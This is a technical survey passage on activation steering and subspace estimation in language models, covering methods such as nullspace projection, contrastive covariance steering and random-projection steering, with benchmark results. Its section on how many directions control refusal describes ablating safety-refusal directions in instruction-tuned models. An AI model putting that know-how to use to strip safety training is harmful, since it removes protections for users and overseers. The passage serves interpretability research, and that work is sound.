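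To remove the information itself, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, an established method that trains a classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats until no linear classifier beats chance or the number of removed directions reaches a limit. On parity and permutations, ablating a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Ablating the larger subspaces removed 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while ablating random subspaces of the same dimension removed at most 3.9%. Two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, fine-tuned on parity, lost 89% and 71% of their accuracy above chance.

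This establishes that the networks depend on something in those subspaces, but the subspaces are far too large to be good estimates of the behavior-controlling subspace. Most contained between 66 and 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions. They are this large for the same reason as in the Gaussian example, where the first classifier finds $h_1$ and, after its removal, the second finds $h_2$, so the method deletes both dimensions although only one controls the behavior. On the bracket task, removing random subspaces of 100 dimensions reduced performance by 31% to 64%, so Jiang compared subspaces of 32 dimensions instead.

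Removing more dimensions can also change which layer appears to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 11.

### How many directions control refusal

Ablating and adding subspaces of increasing size gives a more direct estimate of how many directions matter. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Each added direction should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it.

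One study compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: refusal of harmful requests, learned in safety training, and refusal in general, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything. For each, the researchers computed activation differences for 200 contrasting pairs and used three methods to extract one, two, three or five directions. A response counted as a success only if it was also coherent.

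One direction was enough to control safety refusal, and different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions could not reliably control general refusal. Ablating them had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it also made the responses less coherent. The subspaces for safety refusal had little effect on general refusal.

The result for general refusal is an upper limit on what these estimators achieved and doesn't measure the behavior-controlling subspace itself. If the estimators missed a relevant direction, their five directions could fail even if two correct ones would succeed. Wang and colleagues also built the pairs differently for the two kinds of refusal. The pairs for safety refusal contrasted harmful and harmless prompts, while those for general refusal contrasted refusing and compliant answers to the same question, so the activations for general refusal came from the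 end of an answer the model had already given. The directions that identify a finished refusal may not be the ones that lead the model to refuse.

The sample was also small, with 50 queries and three responses to each. A success rate near 50% then has a standard error of four to seven percentage points, which can hide a modest gain from adding one more direction.

Model size may also matter. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports that a single direction is not enough for refusal in larger models.

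### Learning a subspace by intervention

The methods above estimate a subspace from labels and then test it on the model. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, instead search directly for the smallest subspace that preserves a model's performance when everything outside it stays at its average. If the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis of the subspace and $\mu_0$ is the mean activation on neutral text, they replace each activation with

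$$\mu_0+UU^\top(h-\mu_0)$$

and adjust $U$ by gradient descent until the model's next-token probabilities are as close as possible to the originals. They apply the edit at every token position, so information can't bypass it through other positions in the same layer.

Their task was to judge whether short logical arguments are valid. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. They tested each subspace by keeping only that subspace and, separately, by removing only that subspace, on arguments with new content, new phrasings and invented words. The table gives the two models' average accuracy, where chance is 50%.

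| Test arguments | Unmodified | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 99% | 99% | 51% |
| New phrasings | 97% | 96% | 50% |
| Invented words | 97% | 96% | 51% |

Removing the subspace hardly affected performance on factual knowledge, word recall or multiplication tasks, but keeping only the subspace reduced it to chance or below. Both edits reduced performance on a multi-step deduction task.

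This method needs neither the linearity condition nor labels, because it uses the model's own output as the target. It requires many passes through the model, and it can still find a subspace that controls something other than the intended behavior. In the logic task, the models answered "1" for valid and "2" for invalid. At the last layer tested in Qwen, removing the learned subspace reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions to zero when the answers were also "1" and "2", but had no effect when they were "A" and "B", so the subspace at that layer controlled the choice between the two symbols and not the logic. The subspace at layer 22 passed the same check.

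### A test protocol

These results suggest the following way to test an estimated subspace of dimension $k$:

1. Keep the earlier split into estimation, selection and test prompts, and choose the steering strength on the selection prompts too. Choose the layer by the effect of interventions, because Jiang found that the layer where a classifier is most accurate is often not the one where ablation has the greatest effect. Run the final test on prompts with new topics and new phrasings.
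2. State in advance what each intervention should do. For a behavior that increases along one direction, adding a vector should raise it with one sign and lower it with the other. For a behavior at both extremes, both signs should raise it and ablation to the mean should lower it.
3. Run both interventions. Add $\beta$ and $\Sigma\beta$ separately at several strengths and with both signs, and compare them at equal disturbance to unrelated text. Ablate to the mean, and compare plain projection with the version that uses $\Sigma$.
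4. Repeat everything with several random subspaces of dimension $k$. Include some whose activations vary about as much as those in the estimated subspace, because a typical random direction may carry so little variance that removing it changes almost nothing. For additive steering, give the random vectors the same length, and in a second comparison the same distance in standard deviations.
5. Score the behavior and the coherence of each response together. Suppose ablation reduces hostile answers from 100% to 20%, but half of the remaining answers are nonsense. The success rate is then 40%, not 80%.
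6. After ablation, train a new classifier on the edited activations. If it still predicts the label, the experiment has tested whether the model uses these particular directions, not whether it needs the information.
7. Learn a subspace of dimension $k$ by intervention on the estimation prompts and test it in the same way. Change the response format to make sure that it doesn't merely control which symbol the model outputs. If the learned subspace controls the behavior much better on the test prompts, the estimate has missed something that later layers use. If both work equally well, the principal angles between them show whether they are the same subspace or two different ones with similar effects.

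## Experiments that compare the estimators on language models

Searches have found no study that runs SIR, SAVE or directional regression by name on a language model's activations, so the evidence has to come from tests of their parts. With a binary label, these methods have three parts: the mean difference $\delta$, the multiplication by the inverse covariance that turns $\delta$ into the SIR direction, and the difference between the two groups' covariances, which SAVE and directional regression use in addition to the first two.

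### Mean differences as a baseline

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, measures how well a steered model includes a concept, such as fishing or islands, in its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model rates from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appears, how well the answer fits the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. In the 2025 results, mean differences were among the best detectors of a concept, and they steered better than sparse autoencoders, which take far more compute to train. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

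Later tests gave similar results for sparse autoencoders. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* steered Gemma-2-9B on six behaviors, including sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. Mean differences were better than a sparse autoencoder at raising the probability of all six behaviors and at lowering the probability of five. The AGOP vectors described earlier beat mean differences, but only on some tasks.

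A study of small transformers suggests when the choice of estimator hardly matters. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by a hidden task, such as rolls of one of many biased dice. To predict the next roll, the transformer has to infer which die produced the sequence. A die's *task vector* is the average activation on long sequences from that die, minus the average over all dice. Task vectors are therefore SIR's slice means without whitening, with one slice per die.

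According to Yan and colleagues, linear discriminant analysis, principal components and linear probes all recover the same vectors as the class means if an activation is the sum of a general average, a task vector and a contribution from the current token. One likely reason is that activations for the same die and current token hardly vary after a long sequence, which leaves little within-group covariance for the estimators to treat differently. Prompts for a language model differ in far more ways, so the estimators may not agree there.

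Even in these small networks, the additive structure did not hold when the task was a string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens. Networks that had trained on enough different tasks to handle new ones represented the new tasks in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. A subspace estimated from the training tasks would therefore miss the directions used for new tasks.

### Overlapping groups and inconsistent differences

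One can compute a mean difference for any two sets of prompts, but adding it doesn't always have the intended effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions on Llama 2-7B-Chat. A typical question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. They built a vector for each dataset from 250 pairs of answers and measured how much it shifted the model's preference on 500 other questions. The preference moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

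Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would work. One was consistency, which Braun and colleagues measured by the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall mean difference. The other was how well the two groups separate along $\delta$. They measured this by

$$d' = \frac{|m_1-m_0|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_0^2)/2}},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the groups' average scores along $\delta$ and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variances, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 69% of activations correctly at $d'=1$ and 93% at $d'=3$. Datasets with more consistent differences and better separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

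Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the slope of the model's preference against steering strength, and compared it with a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_0)} .$$

The table gives the range of correlations with steerability across the six models, for all combinations of dataset and layer.

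| Property of the training activations | Correlation with steerability |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Average cosine between individual differences and $\delta$ | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity (how few random projections still separate the groups) | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the set of differences | 0.16 to 0.39 |

The correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74 when they controlled for the dataset, and also when they controlled for the layer.

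This ratio has a simple connection to sampling error. By the earlier formula for the error in the mean difference, with $n$ independent prompts in each group, the cosine between the estimate and the true $\delta$ is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/(n\cdot\mathrm{SNR})}} .$$

With 100 prompts per group, this is 0.71 for a ratio of 0.01 and 0.95 for a ratio of 0.1. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known behavior direction, and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the ratio and how well $\delta$ recovered that direction. The formula predicts a strong relationship in this case because the other features had the same distribution in both groups, so only sampling error could move the estimate away from the right direction.

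The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't detect confounding. In the earlier example with medical prompts, the topic lengthens $\delta$ and tilts it away from the behavior, so the ratio is at least 64% higher than in a balanced design even though the direction is worse.

Vector length may also explain part of the link between separation and steering. Braun and colleagues added each mean difference at its original length, so a longer vector changed the activations more. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same 36 datasets, shows that the more steerable datasets tended to have larger differences between paired activations. This could inflate the correlation between separation and effect size. It explains less well why some questions moved the wrong way, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its direction.

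Inconsistent differences could mean that a behavior depends on several directions, in which case an estimator that returns a subspace might help. They could equally come from variation unrelated to the behavior. The results of these studies can't distinguish between these explanations, because the studies steered only with mean differences and scored only multiple-choice answers.

### Correcting for the covariance

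For a binary label, SIR returns the linear discriminant, so steering with a discriminant is the closest available test of SIR. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* includes such a test on refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it. The researchers computed the mean difference $\delta$ and the discriminant $(\Sigma_W+\gamma I)^{-1}\delta$, scaled them to the same length, and tried adding and ablating each one. The mean difference changed the behavior more often in both models, with both interventions. The gap was widest for ablation, where the discriminant had little effect.

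For addition, this is no surprise, since $\delta$ can be the better vector to add even if SIR has found the right subspace.

The ablation result is weaker evidence about SIR than it seems, because the covariance estimate was probably poor. The paper's main experiments used 128 prompts per group for activations with several thousand entries, and $\gamma$ was 0.0001, far below the constants in Sadeghi and Becker's best detectors. With so few prompts and so small a $\gamma$, the discriminant comes close to a direction along which the training activations in each group don't vary, and ablating it removes very little from a typical activation. The researchers also suspect that the discriminant needed many more samples.

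Braun's thesis also computed linear discriminants, but only to measure separation. The two groups barely overlapped along the discriminant, even in datasets that were hard to steer. However, the thesis fitted and scored each discriminant on the same 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each, so randomly labeled groups would have overlapped just as little. The small overlap is therefore no evidence that the behavior has a clean linear representation. Across the 36 datasets, $d'$ along the discriminant did not correlate significantly with $d'$ along $\delta$.

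### Contrastive covariance steering

The strongest evidence that second moments can help comes from *contrastive covariance steering*. This method uses them to filter the mean difference. It needs examples of the target concept and of several other concepts, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* builds the vector as follows:

1. Average each prompt's activations over its tokens, and compute the mean $\mu_c$ for every concept $c$.
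2. Average these means, giving each concept equal weight, to get the grand mean $\mu_G$. The target's displacement is $\delta_t=\mu_t-\mu_G$.
3. For each concept, compute the scatter around the grand mean, which combines its covariance with its displacement:
$$S_c=\Sigma_c+(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$
4. Subtract $r$ times the average scatter of the other concepts from the target's scatter:
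$$A_t=S_t-r\,\bar S_{\text{other}} .$$
5. Project $\delta_t$ onto the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues, and use the result as the steering vector.

The projection keeps the parts of $\delta_t$ along which the target has a large scatter and the other concepts a small one.

SAVE also compares covariances between groups. For raw predictors, *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments* (2025) writes SAVE's subspace as the column space of $\Sigma^{-1}E[(\Sigma-\operatorname{Var}(h\mid Y))^2]$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ serves to whiten the predictors. Contrastive covariance steering has no such factor, so it gives more weight to directions with large raw variance. Because SAVE squares the difference in covariances, it also keeps directions in which a group varies unusually little. Contrastive covariance steering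 ranks these directions last, although they can be the easiest to estimate accurately.

The role of the class means depends on the number of concepts. With only two, the grand mean is halfway between them and

$$A_t=\Sigma_1-r\,\Sigma_0+\frac{1-r}{4}\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

At $r=1$ the last term vanishes, leaving the difference of covariances that Cook and Lee used, but without whitening. With many concepts, the target's displacement dominates. With 50 other concepts and all the means equally far apart, the other concepts' average squared displacement along $\delta_t$ is 1/2,500 of the target's.

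The steering vector is a projected mean difference whichever subspace is used. If a behavior appears at both extremes of a coordinate and the target's mean equals the grand mean, $\delta_t$ is zero and so is the steering vector, although SAVE would find that direction.

### Removing a topic without topic labels

A small calculation shows how the filter can remove a confound. Suppose 90% of the target's prompts are about medicine, compared with 20% for a large number of other concepts. Let the behavior shift and the topic shift be equally long and at right angles, and let the remaining noise be the same in every direction. In the plane of the two shifts, with the behavior first, and leaving out the noise because it doesn't affect the eigenvectors,

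$$A_t=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.7\\ 0.7 & 0.58-0.16\,r\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry 0.58 is the target's mean squared distance from the grand mean along the topic direction, and 0.16 is the same quantity for the other concepts. Keeping one eigenvector gives these angles between the steering vector and the behavior's direction:

| Steering vector | Angle |
|---|---|
| $\delta_t$ without projection | 35° |
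| Projected with $r=1$ | 34° |
| Projected with $r=10$ | 17° |
| Projected with $r=100$ | 2° |

The filter works here because the other concepts' prompts also vary in topic. But it needs a large $r$, which also suppresses any part of the target concept that varies within other concepts.

The researchers ran a similar test on ten AxBench concepts. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and compared training sets with natural topic proportions to equally large sets that drew about 90% of their examples from one group. The unprojected vector here was $\delta_t$, the difference from the grand mean, rather than the usual difference between two groups.

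| With skewed topics | Unprojected $\delta_t$ | Contrastive covariance steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the topic direction | 0.849 | 0.071 |
| AxBench score | 0.306 | 0.543 |
| Loss compared with natural proportions | 46% | 12% |

When the researchers used the topic annotations to remove the topic direction from $\delta_t$, the score was 0.583. Contrastive covariance steering achieved most of this improvement without the annotations.

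It can't remove a confound that belongs to the target alone. If every example of the target ends with a full stop and no other example does, the full stop's direction has no scatter in the other concepts, so in the matrix $A_t$ it looks just like the concept itself.

### Results in four domains

The main experiments tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in four domains: AxBench concepts, truthfulness, the Big Five personality traits and emotions. Contrastive covariance steering scored highest of seven steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and domain. On AxBench it beat mean differences by 75% to 151%. The table gives the results for Gemma. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

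| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Big Five | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive, $k=32$ and $r=1$ | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting still had the highest AxBench scores for every model, from 0.97 to 1.05, but it fell behind in the other three domains. Over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, from 93% to 80% with contrastive covariance steering, and from 36% to 10% with mean differences. In a separate study, 23 human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the judge model did.

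Part of the method's advantage comes from uneven tuning. The researchers chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept by cross-validation, whereas the mean difference has only one adjustable setting, its strength. With the same $k$ and $r$ for every concept, the method still outperformed every other method in ten of the 12 combinations, and on AxBench it scored 0.61 in Llama, compared with 0.31 for mean differences. But it did slightly worse than the mean difference on personality traits in Gemma. For five of the 21 combinations of model and emotion, cross-validation resulted in $r=0$, which removes the contrast with other concepts.

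The advantage also depends on the minimum fluency and relevance required. With no minimum, contrastive covariance steering raised AxBench scores by an average of 404% over no steering, while the best competing method raised them by 198%. Only 11 of the 50 concepts met the strictest minimum that any concept met with every method, and for those the increases were 91% and 87%.

In an ablation study of the method's components, projecting the ordinary mean difference onto the contrastive subspace raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points, which suggests that the filter itself helps. Five to ten other concepts were enough to get most of the benefit. Unlike the work on refusal's dimensionality, none of these experiments removed the subspace from the activations. They show that projecting onto the subspace produces a better vector to add, but not that the subspace contains all the directions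 that control the behavior.

### Mean differences after a random projection

Another way to use second moments is to transform the activations first, so that a difference in spread becomes a difference in means. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* multiplies each activation by a random matrix with 8,192 or 16,384 rows and passes every resulting number through a leaky ReLU. This function leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a slope $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the same as

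$$\sigma_s(t)=\frac{1+s}{2}\,t+\frac{1-s}{2}\,|t| .$$

The method then adds the mean difference of the transformed activations and maps the result back to the original space.

The term $|t|$ captures the spread. In the earlier example of a behavior that appears when $|h_1|$ exceeds 0.6745, $h_1$ averages zero in both groups, but $|h_1|$ averages 1.27 with the behavior and 0.32 without it. For $s=0.5$, the mean of $\sigma_s(h_1)$ therefore differs between the groups by 0.24. The paper proves more generally that the transformation can increase the separation between groups, but its lower bound on the added signal is positive only if the groups' total variances differ enough compared with their means. If one feature has a higher variance with the behavior and another has a variance lower by the same amount, the bound does not guarantee any added signal.

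Better separation doesn't guarantee that steering changes the behavior in the intended direction. Suppose the only two projections are $h_1$ and $-h_1$. An activation with $h_1=1$ becomes $(1,\,-0.5)$. Adding the mean difference $(0.24,\,0.24)$ gives $(1.24,\,-0.26)$, undoing the leaky ReLU gives $(1.24,\,-0.53)$, and mapping back gives $h_1=0.88$. By symmetry, $-1$ moves to $-0.88$. The edit moves both extremes toward the middle, which no fixed vector can do. However, adding the difference is supposed to make the behavior more likely, and here it makes it less likely. Subtracting the difference has the opposite effect. As with inverted steering vectors, one has to find the sign by testing.

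On the six behaviors in Gemma-2-9B, the random projection did better than the ordinary mean difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was short-sightedness, where the mean difference raised the probability of the chosen answer to 0.82 and the random projection raised it to 0.67. The comparisons used whichever of two strengths worked better for each method in each direction. The same nominal strength may produce a larger push after the projection, and the experiment did not equalize the pushes, so larger pushes could explain some of the random projection's gains.

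The gains in truthfulness over a method based on ordinary mean differences were small. With steering at every token, the combined score for true and informative answers rose from 40.6 to 42.2 in Gemma-2-2B and from 37.1 to 39.1 in Llama-3-8B. The test set had about 40 questions, so one answer is worth about 2.5 points, more than either gain.
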